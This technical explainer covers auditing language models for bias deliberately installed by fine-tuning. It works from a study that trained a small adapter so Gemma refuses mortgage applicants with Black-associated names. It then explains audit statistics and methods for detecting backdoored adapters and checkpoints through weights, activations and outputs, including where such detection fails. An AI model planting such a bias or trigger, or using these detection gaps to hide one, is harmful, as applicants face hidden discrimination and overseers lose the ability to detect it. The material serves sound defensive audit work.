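*Bits That Count* reports that a single example can sometimes be enough for elicitation, because the model may already be able to follow several rules and the example shows it which one to use. As the training set grows, the EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but rises at first in teaching. After a model was taught a skill in advance, learning a related task looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

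EDL also helps judge whether an adapter is large enough. According to Donoway and colleagues, adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at about 1 bit or more in teaching. These thresholds come from experiments and have no theoretical explanation yet.

A rough calculation for the mortgage adapter is possible. Suppose again that the base model gives 27% of applicants a 98% probability of approval and everyone else 2%. If it learned nothing during its first pass through the 500 applications with Black-associated names, the "deny" labels would cost about 770 bits in total. Spread over 5,888 parameters, that is 0.13 bits each. (The applications with White-associated names add little, because their targets were the base model's own answers.)

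Learning the bias requires far less information than an adapter can store. The adapter was probably large enough to learn the bias even if it was new to the model, so the adapter's small size is not evidence that the bias was already there.

A low EDL would not settle whether the bias was already in the model either. Gemma already distinguishes the names, so training could create a new rule just by connecting that distinction to the decision, which may take very little information. Donoway and colleagues also stress that EDL depends on the training method and measures improvement in prediction, not what the model represents internally. EDL is more useful for comparing the racial rule with other rules that the same adapter learns in the same way.

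### Three experiments that could decide

Tripathy and Buckmann could make these comparisons by training the adapter on, say, 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 pairs and testing it after each. They saved their first copy of the adapter after a full pass through all 500 pairs, so their results can't show whether the model learned the rule from the first few pairs or needed hundreds.

| Experiment | If safety training suppressed a bias | If training attached a new rule |
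|---|---|---|
| Refuse an arbitrary set of names from one racial group | Harder to learn than the racial rule | Harder to learn than the racial rule |
| Refuse White-associated names instead | Needs more examples than the original rule in Gemma | Needs about as many examples |
| Train the pretrained-only model | Shows a gap before any training on names, or needs fewer examples | Shows no gap beforehand and needs about as many examples |

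If the names to refuse were chosen arbitrarily, the adapter would have to memorise them. The test would have to reuse those names with new financial details, because nothing would connect them to other names. Both readings predict that this rule would be harder to learn than the racial one, so the experiment could not distinguish between them. A more informative experiment would use two groups of names that Gemma distinguishes as well as it does the racial groups, but that carry no stereotype about credit. If Gemma learned to refuse one of those groups as quickly as it learned the racial rule, prejudice would not be needed to explain the result.

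Reversing the target is a cleaner test because the names, forms and starting approval rates stay the same, and those rates were almost equal for the two groups. If Gemma needed 10 pairs to learn to refuse Black-associated names but 200 to learn to refuse White-associated ones, that would be strong evidence of an existing link. Steering had the opposite asymmetry in Qwen, so if the suppression reading is right, Qwen should need fewer pairs to learn to refuse White-associated names than Black-associated ones.

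Equal numbers would be harder to interpret, because a latent prejudice might make the original rule easier to learn while safety training against discrimination made it harder, and the two effects could cancel out. Karvonen and Marks's results on hiring make this plausible.

The pretrained-only model has not had that safety training, so comparing it with the instruction-tuned version would help separate the two effects. It would first have to learn to judge applications, perhaps from examples that omit names and are labeled only by credit. If a paired-name audit then found a gap, the bias would have come from pretraining, and the equal treatment in the instruction-tuned Gemma would be good evidence that safety training had suppressed it. If the audit found no gap and both versions needed about the same number of examples to learn the racial rule, there would be little reason to think that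 safety training had been suppressing a bias.

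## How to test whether a bias is consistent

Tripathy and Buckmann report that they could fine-tune Gemma for "consistent bias". "Consistent" can mean that the bias holds for names that were not in the training set, for applications with new financial details, in every model that the same training produces, or across other wordings, answer formats and kinds of decision. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

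Tripathy and Buckmann tested consistency across names and applications together, using 500 test pairs with both new names and new financial details. They also checked consistency across training runs by repeating the procedure with three seeds. They report no tests of the tuned models with other wordings, ratings from 0 to 9, free-text answers or decisions outside mortgage lending.

An audit should report the strength of a bias both as a gap in percentage points and as a share of the approval rate for White-associated names, because the two measures can rank prompts differently. The two most effective prompts in Tripathy and Buckmann's search for discriminatory prompts produced gaps of 27.6 and 21.6 points between the approval rates for White-associated and Black-associated names. The prompt with the smaller gap was harsher in relative terms, since it left the approval rate for Black-associated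 names 89% below the rate for White-associated names, compared with 73% for the other prompt.

For all four claims, the auditor builds matched pairs, fixes the prompt, records decisions and margins, counts the discordant pairs, tests them for significance, and then repeats the audit with other wordings and tasks.

### Building the pairs and fixing the prompt

The names for the matched pairs should come from large pools. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names for each group, each on at most 12 résumés. Combining first names and surnames can make a pool look more varied than it is. The list in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, yields about 500 full names for White men from only 19 first names.

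An auditor must also pair both groups of names with the same applications, which is easy to get wrong when testing only a sample of the possible combinations. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made this mistake in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when they tested reworded instructions for rating job applicants. Their schedule happened to put Black-associated names on weaker applications, whose ratings under the original instructions averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White-associated names. In the raw results, the new wording appeared to have created a racial penalty, but the penalty disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications.

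The auditor should choose the prompt before seeing any results and put only one application in each prompt. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time and described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They never described it that way when they saw a single application. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a racial preference, but a test that always produces ties cannot measure such a preference.

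Running some prompts twice shows how often decisions change even when the prompt doesn't. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which six models changed their actions in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical reruns. Discordant pairs are evidence that names matter only if they are more common than such changes. Tripathy and Buckmann read the two scores directly from the model instead of sampling an answer, so their audit should have much less of this noise.

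When more than two groups are compared, random variation can look like bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* that the difference between the highest and lowest of six group scores will be about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two reruns, even if names have no effect. An earlier draft of their paper treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

### Why the auditor should record margins

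Comparing margins can detect a shift that comparing approval rates would miss. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the margin for Black-associated names by 0.2 on average, and the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose about 20 of 500 applicants have margins between −0.5 and 0.5, with a similar density just outside that range. The audit would find roughly 16 discordant pairs, with only the White-associated name approved in 10 and only the Black-associated name approved in 6. The gap in approval rates would be 0.8 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). But the average difference in margins has a standard error of 1/√500, or 0.045, so a shift of 0.2 is more than four standard errors from zero.

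This makes margins a good early warning, but they do not replace checking decisions. A lower margin does no immediate harm to an applicant the model would have refused anyway, though it could matter later if the lender relaxed its threshold or used the scores to set interest rates. An average margin can also hide shifts in opposite directions, so the auditor should look at strong, borderline and weak applications separately.

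### Testing the discordant pairs

Before training, Gemma gave different decisions for the two names in 22 of 1,500 pairs. Of these, 12 favoured the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one. McNemar's test treats each of these pairs as a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10. That includes every split except 11 to 11, which has a probability of 16.8% in 22 tosses, so the p-value is 1 − 0.168, or 0.83.

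For larger counts, auditors often use an approximation. If w pairs favour the White-associated name and b the Black-associated one, they calculate

χ² = (|w − b| − 1)²/(w + b)

and look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here it is 1/22, or 0.045, which also gives a p-value of 0.83.

A p-value this high does not prove that the gap is zero. With n pairs, the standard error of the gap is

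√(w + b − (w − b)²/n)/n

which is 0.31 points in this case. The 95% range for the true gap runs from about half a point in favour of Black-associated names to three quarters of a point in favour of White-associated ones. The audit was therefore large enough to rule out a gap of even one point for these names and applications.

In an invented audit of 500 pairs, 14 favour the White-associated name and 4 favour the Black-associated one. Of the 262,144 possible sequences of 18 coin tosses, 8,096 split at least this unevenly in either direction, so the p-value is 0.03. The gap is two points, with a range of about 0.3 to 3.7. This is fairly good evidence of a bias, but the size of the bias is very uncertain. If the counts had been 40 and 30, the gap would still have been two points, but the p-value would have been 0.28. An audit should report both counts, because the gap alone does not show how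 strong the evidence is.

A p-value of 0.03 is also weaker evidence if the auditor has run many tests. In 36 tests of a fair model, about two p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran tested 36 differences across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't if the same few names keep recurring. If one name accounted for 10 of the 14 pairs in the invented audit, the model might be reacting to that name rather than to race. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) gives an extreme example from a study of bias in job-matching models. A standard test gave a p-value of practically zero for a trivial difference of 0.0046 because it treated up to 290 million comparisons among a few thousand biographies as independent.

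Resampling can correct for the dependence between test pairs that share an advertisement or a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used four pairs for each job advertisement, so they repeatedly drew whole advertisements at random and recalculated the gap each time. In a mortgage audit with few names, the auditor should resample names in the same way.

### Repeating the audit with other wordings and tasks

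The auditor should next change one feature at a time: the wording of the instructions, the letters that stand for approve and deny, the answer format, and finally the kind of decision. It is hard to predict which of these changes will matter. Vohra and Ravikiran found that wording had no clear effect on racial differences in job ratings, and they found no clear difference between ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. But *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked six models to choose a name to fill a blank in a sentence, and found that the bias depended heavily on the sentence.

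Conclusions about a model's bias can also depend on which output the test measures. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for each candidate. The average salary estimate was higher for men in every test, by 0.98% to 2.82%, while the job lists differed only slightly by gender. Some of the salary gap came from the wording of the résumés, which used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

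Bias may also enter before the final decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage files, reports that models were more likely to label a money transfer as foreign if the sender had a non-English name, by an average of 58.3 points. An audit of loan approvals alone could miss this, even though such a label might delay an application.

Asking a model to explain its decisions does not reliably make them fairer. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in hiring, found that asking for a rationale increased the bias in some of them. The mortgage adapter could therefore have a weaker or stronger effect when the model explains its decision than when it answers with a single letter.

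To make a claim about race, and not only about names, an auditor also has to vary how the application signals race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with requests for advice, signalling race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Lists of names that barely overlapped produced nearly identical changes in the answers. Across kinds of cue, however, the race the model favoured under a single cue differed from the majority result in 32% of cases.

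The audit also needs repeating when the model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested a model hosted by its provider and found a different pattern of bias a year later under the same name. A downloaded model stays the same until someone changes the file, but any further fine-tuning makes the old audit out of date.

### What a sample can miss

If exceptions to a rule occur at rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is close to 3/n, so an auditor who sees no exceptions can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the approximation is poor for very small samples.

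Even if the mortgage adapter had refused every applicant with a Black-associated name in Tripathy and Buckmann's test (they do not report that it did), it could still make exceptions elsewhere. The table shows how often, assuming that the test used six Black-associated names and that the base model would have approved 27% of the applicants.

| What the sample contains | Number | Highest plausible rate of exceptions |
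|---|---|---|
| Prompt wordings | 1 | 95% |
| Training runs | 3 | 63% |
| Black-associated names | 6 | 39% |
| Applicants whom the base model would have approved | about 136 | 2.2% |
| All applicants with Black-associated names | 500 | 0.6% |

These limits rest on the generous assumption that each item is a random draw from all the names, runs or wordings of interest. Even then, 500 perfect results would be strong evidence about new applications with the same names, weak evidence about other names, and almost no evidence about other prompts. The 0.6% limit is also misleading because Gemma would have refused most of those 500 applicants anyway.

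The same rule applies to an audit that finds no bias. If none of 500 pairs is discordant, up to 0.6% of all pairs could still be discordant, or 6,000 in a million applications. With a small sample, an audit can miss much larger biases. In one of their studies, Young and Matthews found no significant racial difference in opioid decisions but could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

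Planting a bias of known size can show whether an audit is sensitive enough. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their medical triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An audit that misses a planted bias cannot rule out a real one of the same size.

### How an audit can mislead

Names can signal social class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues asked a model to classify the names in their test, it almost always identified the intended race, but the social class it assigned also varied with race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, cites evidence that people see Black names as less distinctively Black when highly educated mothers often choose them. A list of very distinctive names may therefore exaggerate class differences.

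The tokenizer can also split the two groups of names differently. Of the 60 names used in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), it split 16 of the 18 Black-associated names into several pieces, but only 8 of the 18 White-associated ones. An adapter that responds to rare or fragmented names could therefore appear to respond to race.

Whether the model is responding to race or to something else about the name, such as the social class it suggests, makes little difference to the applicants it refuses, but it matters for predicting who else the model will refuse. An auditor can test this by including Black-associated names that suggest a higher class, White-associated names that suggest a lower one, and unusual names from both groups. If the model mostly refuses the lower-class names in both groups, class is probably a better explanation than race.

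Approval rates near 0% or 100% can hide a bias too. If a model approves 2% of applicants with White-associated names and rejects everyone with a Black-associated name, the gap is only two points, the same as in the invented audit of 14 pairs against 4. If a model approves everyone, as the pretrained-only Gemma did, the gap is zero even if the names shift every margin. The auditor should include many borderline applications, and some strong ones to check whether good credit protects an applicant from the bias.

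A bias may also appear only with certain inputs. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, racial gaps emerged when the prompts included realistic details about the company. Averages can hide this kind of pattern. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) fine-tuned three models to reduce gender bias and then tested other kinds of bias. Overall results mostly improved, but all three models became more biased about physical appearance when questions lacked enough information for a definite answer.

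A deliberate trigger is even harder to find. A single fixed vector can be enough to make a model behave differently when the trigger is present, and an ordinary set of applications may never contain it. The 3/n rule can't rule out such a trigger, because it covers only inputs like those in the sample. Testing more applications of the same kind would not help, but checking the weights or activations might.

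### What recent audits have found

| Audit | Decision | Difference between the copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann, before training | Mortgage approval, Gemma | Name | Gap of 0.13 points, well within chance |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mortgage approval, four models | Neighbourhood data | Up to 20.6 points against minority neighbourhoods |
| Gao and colleagues | Job interview, 14 models | Name | From 2.12 points in favour of White-associated names to 3.01 in favour of Black-associated ones |
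| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending and triage, five models | Name | No difference significant after correction |

When only the applicant's name differs, the gaps are usually small, and newer models often favour Black applicants. In Gao and colleagues' audit, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured White-associated names. Seven of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black-associated names, even after correction for the number of models. The other six also favoured Black-associated names, but by smaller margins that were not significant after correction.

 

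Names can affect many decisions even when the gap is small. GPT-oss-120b's gap was only 0.16 points, but it made different decisions about the two copies in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs. It invited only about 13% of candidates to interview, so when it invited at least one copy in a pair, it rejected the other more than half the time. Some of these differences may be run-to-run noise, which Gao and colleagues did not measure separately.

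Neighbourhood data produced much larger gaps. Agarwal and colleagues compared 8,373 pairs of applications. All the pairs were based on real applications that lenders had denied, so the gaps might differ among typical applicants. Mistral-7B's approval decisions were almost the same for both kinds of neighbourhood. But when it denied both copies of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the copy from the minority neighbourhood, which could leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

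A single model's result can depend heavily on the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed Tripathy and Buckmann's audit when tested by name, but it denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, it favoured Black-associated names more strongly than any other model did.

A gap of 20 points or more by name in a fine-tuned model would be far outside the range that Gao and colleagues found in hiring. But a large gap alone does not prove that someone installed a bias, since unmodified models can also produce large gaps when the cue is something other than a name. An auditor can check this by running the same pairs through the base model and comparing the two gaps. If only the fine-tuned model discriminates, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

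## How to check a released model or adapter for a small change

A paired-name audit finds a bias only if the auditor thinks to test for it. An auditor can also look for a change in the weights or activations without knowing what it does. How much this reveals depends on whether the auditor has a separate adapter file, a merged checkpoint with its base model, a checkpoint with no known base, or only the model's outputs.

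Most research on such checks concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. An installed bias also depends on the input, but its "trigger" is a large group of common names. None of the studies below tested a decision rule like the mortgage adapter's, so their detection rates are only a rough guide.

### A separate adapter file

An adapter file is the easiest thing to check because it contains only the change. Its configuration file gives the rank, and the labels on the stored matrices show which parts of the model they modify. For the mortgage adapter, an auditor would find two lists of numbers attached to the value projection of the 37th layer. The auditor could then run the same mortgage applications with and without the adapter to see which decisions change.

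Public libraries hold too many adapters to test each one this way, so researchers have tried to screen them by their weights alone. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of the four attention projections, which describe how large the change is, how much of it lies in its strongest direction and how extreme its individual entries are. They trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The classifier made no mistakes in any of three model families.

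The method raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested ranks from 8 to 32. The method would lose much of its information at rank one, because a rank-one change has only one direction and so always looks as concentrated as possible, whether or not it is harmful.

A weight statistic that works on one model can also fail on another. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured how much the size of the change varied between the adapted matrices. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this variation separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. For the 7-billion version, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter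 at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The mortgage adapter changes a single matrix, so there would be no variation to measure.

Lelle had more success transferring a behavioural test, which added various phrases before the prompts and recorded how the answers changed. The threshold from the smaller Qwen model also worked on the larger one.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) compared checking weights with checking outputs on the same adapters. The base model was a 270-million-parameter Gemma that writes code, and the backdoor made it send web requests to a different address. A program summarised the weight change on one page by listing the words it affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and judged whether the model did anything else that affected security.

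This method detected 40 of 47 backdoored models made with full fine-tuning and raised 7 false alarms among 320 clean ones. It detected none of the 48 backdoored adapters. Half of the page describes the MLP in the last layer, and that half was empty because these adapters had changed only attention.

GPT-6 Astra did much better when given a summary of the outputs. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tuned model over six ordinary tasks and their correct answers, then listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, yet the backdoor showed in 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models.

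| Study | What the check uses | Backdoored adapters found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Weights | 50 of 50 in each model family | 0 of 50 in each |
| Lelle, smaller Qwen model | Weights | All, with a threshold set on the same adapters | None |
| Lelle, smaller Qwen model | Answers to prompts without phrases close to the trigger | 83% to 87% | None |
| Bulut | Weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
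| Bulut | Output probabilities | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when scanning a large library of adapters. At 2%, a scan of 100,000 clean adapters would flag 2,000, and someone would have to examine each one.

For the mortgage adapter, the result of an output comparison would depend on the names on the auditor's forms. The training loss discouraged changes to the outputs for White-associated names, so if all the forms had such names, the two models might look almost the same. Forms with names from both groups should reveal the difference, and using them would already amount to a small paired-name audit.

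### A merged checkpoint and its base model

A merged checkpoint contains no separate adapter, but an auditor who has the base model can recover the change by subtracting one set of weights from the other. For each matrix, the difference is

D = W_suspect − W_base

In an exactly merged mortgage model, D would be zero for 335 of the 336 weight matrices in the language layers. For the remaining matrix, the value projection of the 37th layer, D would equal αbaᵀ, where a and b are the adapter's two lists of numbers.

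The auditor can then split D into rank-one pieces with the singular value decomposition, which LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA also use:

D = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …

where v, u and σ are the input direction, output direction and strength of each piece. The rank of D is the number of strengths that are not zero. For the mortgage adapter, only σ_1 would be above zero, and the other 2,047 would be zero. The direction v_1 would match a and u_1 would match b, apart from their lengths and a possible change of sign in both.

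For example, if a = (1, 0, 3), b = (2, 1) and α = 1, the rows of D are (2, 0, 6) and (1, 0, 3), which are both multiples of a. The first strength is √50, or about 7.1, and the second is zero.

In the two-byte format that Gemma uses, rounding would erase a change of 0.00005 to a weight of about 0.02 but keep almost all of the same change to a weight of about 0.002. The stored difference is therefore the rank-one pattern with gaps where the original weights were large. These gaps add many small singular values, but one singular value should still be much larger than the rest unless rounding has removed nearly all of the change.

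Quantization, which stores weights with even fewer digits to save memory, changes nearly every matrix a little. The auditor should quantize the base model in the same way before subtracting, if the method is known. If it isn't, the rank-one change may still be visible. Suppose the quantization errors are independent and have a typical size of s. In a matrix of 3,840 by 2,048, they produce singular values of up to about

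(√3,840 + √2,048)s = 107s

A rank-one change whose entries have a typical size of e produces a single value of

√(3,840 × 2,048)e = 2,804e

The change therefore stands out once e is more than about s/26, so an auditor could find it even when the error in each entry is many times larger than the change. This is only an estimate, because real quantization errors aren't fully independent.

Further training can obscure a small change more thoroughly. In three of Bulut's fully fine-tuned models, the 16 strongest directions accounted for only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to the MLP's output matrix in a typical layer, whereas one direction accounts for all of a rank-one change. If someone later trains a second adapter on the same matrix, the decomposition will usually return mixtures of the two changes, because the directions it produces are always orthogonal.

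An auditor can find a change without learning what it does. A rank-one change to one value projection could make a model refuse certain applicants or make all its answers shorter, and the auditor cannot tell which from the rank or size of the difference.

An auditor could use the recovered direction v_1 as a test by running mortgage forms with many different names through the model and measuring how strongly the vectors entering the 37th layer point along it. If forms with Black-associated names consistently scored higher, that would be a strong reason to run a full audit. It would not prove that the model's decisions are biased, because the adapter could respond to a difference that has little effect on the decision.

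Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, automated a similar search for triggers in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the directions of the weight change in the matrices that take the residual stream as input, including the value projection. The trigger came first or second in some of their backdoored models, but it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model has learned to detect a token, but not that the token changes its behaviour.

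Their ranking also scores one token at a time and uses only the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token. Many names span several tokens, and the mortgage adapter is in a much later layer, so it would be better to test with whole forms.

The other direction, u_1, can show what the change adds. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated output directions into words, accounting for how later layers usually transform them. Their best method put a word related to the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including a model trained to take a negative view of Elon Musk. However, they knew which words to look for, unlike an auditor.

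That method examines only the attention output projection and the MLP's down projection. Neither changes in the mortgage model, so the method would find nothing there. An auditor needs to compute the difference in every matrix, and to pass a change in a value projection through the output projection before translating it into words. Even then, the mortgage adapter might yield only "B" or "deny", and a lender's stricter policy would give the same result.

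A statement of the fine-tuning's purpose can help the auditor interpret a change. Bulut's reviewer flagged 1 of the 47 models, instead of 40, when the statement allowed the new web address. But a list of affected words would not show whether a model trained to be stricter was stricter with everyone.

The directions can also help monitor a model in use. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change in each attention output and down projection. They recorded the normal range of alignment between activations and each direction, then flagged any input whose activations fell outside that range. In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, this caught 93% to 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

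In the ninth set-up it caught only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. Names would cause the same problem. If a lender's usual applications include many Black-associated names, the adapter's response to those names would fall within a monitor's normal range.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

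Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

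They interpreted this average difference by translating it into words and by using it as a steering vector to see what the fine-tuned model would write. With a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, both methods produced text about baking.

They then gave these results to an automated investigator, a GPT-5 agent that had to work out what a model had been trained to do. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained to state false facts or give harmful advice, and others to play a word game or express a love of cats. With the activation results and five questions to each pair of models, the investigator identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator got most of the details right for only 30%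 of the models.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a topic, a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. The trace was weaker when they trained on fewer examples. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

It is unclear whether the method would detect a change of 5,888 parameters. The mortgage forms are almost identical, which should make a trace more likely, but there were only 1,000 of them, whereas Minder and colleagues used 40,000 training examples in one set of their experiments.

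The standard version would fail on the mortgage model because Gemma's middle layer is the 24th and the adapter is in the 37th. The two models' activations are identical before the 37th layer, so their average difference at the 24th would be zero. The auditor would have to compare every layer, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. This would also show where the change begins, since the 37th layer would be the first in which the activations differed.

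A trace in the later layers might still not reveal discrimination. Averaging over random text shows the adapter's average effect, which might be a push towards "deny", but not whether the push is stronger for some names. The auditor could learn more by comparing the two models on matched mortgage forms. A larger difference between the models for Black-associated names would point directly to a rule that depends on the name.

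The method also depends on the change affecting ordinary text. Comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text was much less reliable when Petrowitsch and colleagues tested models that behaved almost like their base unless the trigger was present. Nobody has reported how much the mortgage adapter affects such text.

### A checkpoint with no known base

If a checkpoint differs from a public base model only by a small merged change, the base is usually easy to identify. Nearly all the checkpoint's matrices are identical to the base's, so comparing a few of them with those of likely candidates should be enough. The base is harder to identify if later training has changed every weight, and impossible to obtain if the developer never released it.

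For some checks, a close relative of the base model may be good enough as the comparison. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test using the pretrained-only version of each model, so the difference also included all of its chat training. The investigator did about as well as before. But these models had been trained on false facts, and a much smaller change could be harder to separate from chat training.

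Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without a base model, by decomposing the weights instead of the difference from the base. It detected every trigger in some models but was close to guessing in others. An auditor with only one checkpoint could not tell which kind of model they had.

Another approach is to look inside the model for a representation of race. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

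x ≈ f_1v_1 + f_2v_2 + …

The directions v are called features, and most of the numbers f are zero for any given text. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a language, so a list of the active ones can roughly describe what the model is representing.

Tripathy and Buckmann applied Gemma Scope 2, a published set of these autoencoders for Gemma 3, to the unmodified model at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they estimated how much its activity differed between Black-associated and White-associated names after controlling for the financial details and county. None of the features with the largest differences had a meaning related to race, even though steering had shown that the model separates the two groups.

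They offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread over many features rather than held in one, or the dictionaries, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to include a feature for race. A third possibility is that the autoencoder, which only approximates the activations, lost the difference between the groups, because it averaged only about 1% of the activations' size.

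The result is a reason not to rely on these tools to clear a model. A model may be able to tell racial groups apart and discriminate between them even if the tools find no feature for race. An autoencoder trained on the original model learned its features from that model's activations, so it may also lack a feature for a direction that the adapter adds.

Steering is better at revealing a latent bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann recommend adding it to fairness audits. But it could not show that someone had altered a model, since it also reversed decisions in the unmodified Gemma.

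### Access to outputs only

When a company offers a model only through a website or a programming interface, an auditor can't examine its weights but can compare its answers with those of other models. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding topics on which one model is unusually consistent and disagrees with the rest. They first showed that such a stance is easy to train and needs no unusual trigger word. After LoRA fine-tuning on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 answers on other subjects, Mistral-7B's answers about that person averaged 2.0 out of 5 for sentiment, compared with 3.8 for other questions.

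To search for such stances, they gave five models 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics and collected six answers to each prompt. Another language model grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated a suspicion score:

S = 0.4C + 0.6D

C is 100 when all six answers have the same meaning and falls as they become more varied. D, also from 0 to 100, measures how many of the other models disagree and how strongly. A model needed a score of at least 85 and had to disagree with at least 60% of the other models (here, three of the four). If all six of its answers agreed, D had to be at least 75.

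The method flagged at least one model on 9 of the 12 topics. For example, it flagged GPT-4o for treating cautious positions on climate change as undermining urgent action. Min and colleagues stress that a flag is only a reason to investigate. A model may differ from others because of its training data, and the score does not measure which answer is correct.

For mortgage decisions, an auditor should compare approval gaps between models instead of individual answers. A single denial is not suspicious, because Gemma refused most applicants before any fine-tuning. But a gap of 25 percentage points in one model would need an explanation if several others had gaps close to zero on the same matched forms. This comparison would miss a bias that all the models shared.

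An auditor can also ask the model whether it treats applicants differently. Some fine-tuned models describe their new habits correctly, and the chat-only investigator in Minder and colleagues' study did best with the word-game models, which openly talked about the game. An admission would be a useful lead, but a denial would mean very little because the mortgage adapter was trained only to choose between two letters, not to describe the new rule. A tuned Gemma might well say that it never considers race, as the original probably would, and still refuse an applicant because of their name.

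## How to protect fine-tuning pipelines and open-weight releases

An organisation that fine-tunes a model itself can track the weights it started from, the data it used and the files it deployed, so it does not have to wait and search the finished file for changes. Suppose a lender downloads an open-weight model, trains an adapter on its past mortgage decisions and uses the result to assess new applications. A bias could enter at six stages.

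| Stage | By intent | By accident | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Someone alters the model before the lender downloads it | The developer's own training left a bias | Check the developer's signature, then audit the base model |
| Training data | A supplier or employee slants the examples | Past decisions were unfair, or a stray detail in the files predicts refusal | Record where the data came from, compare past approvals by group |
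| Training job | An engineer changes the loss or swaps the data | Training for another purpose weakens the model's restraint | Have a second person approve the code and data, then audit the result |
| Adapter store | Someone uploads or replaces an adapter | A team picks the wrong version | Limit who can upload, identify approved adapters by hash |
| Merge | Someone adds an extra adapter | Two adapters that are harmless alone interact badly | Repeat the merge from the recorded parts and compare the files |
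| Serving | Someone loads another adapter or edits the prompt | Compression or a new prompt shifts borderline decisions | Allow only approved files and prompts, audit the running system |

### What hashes and signatures can guarantee

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight produces a different string. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes model signing software that computes a hash for each of the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the manifest, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check them against the manifest.

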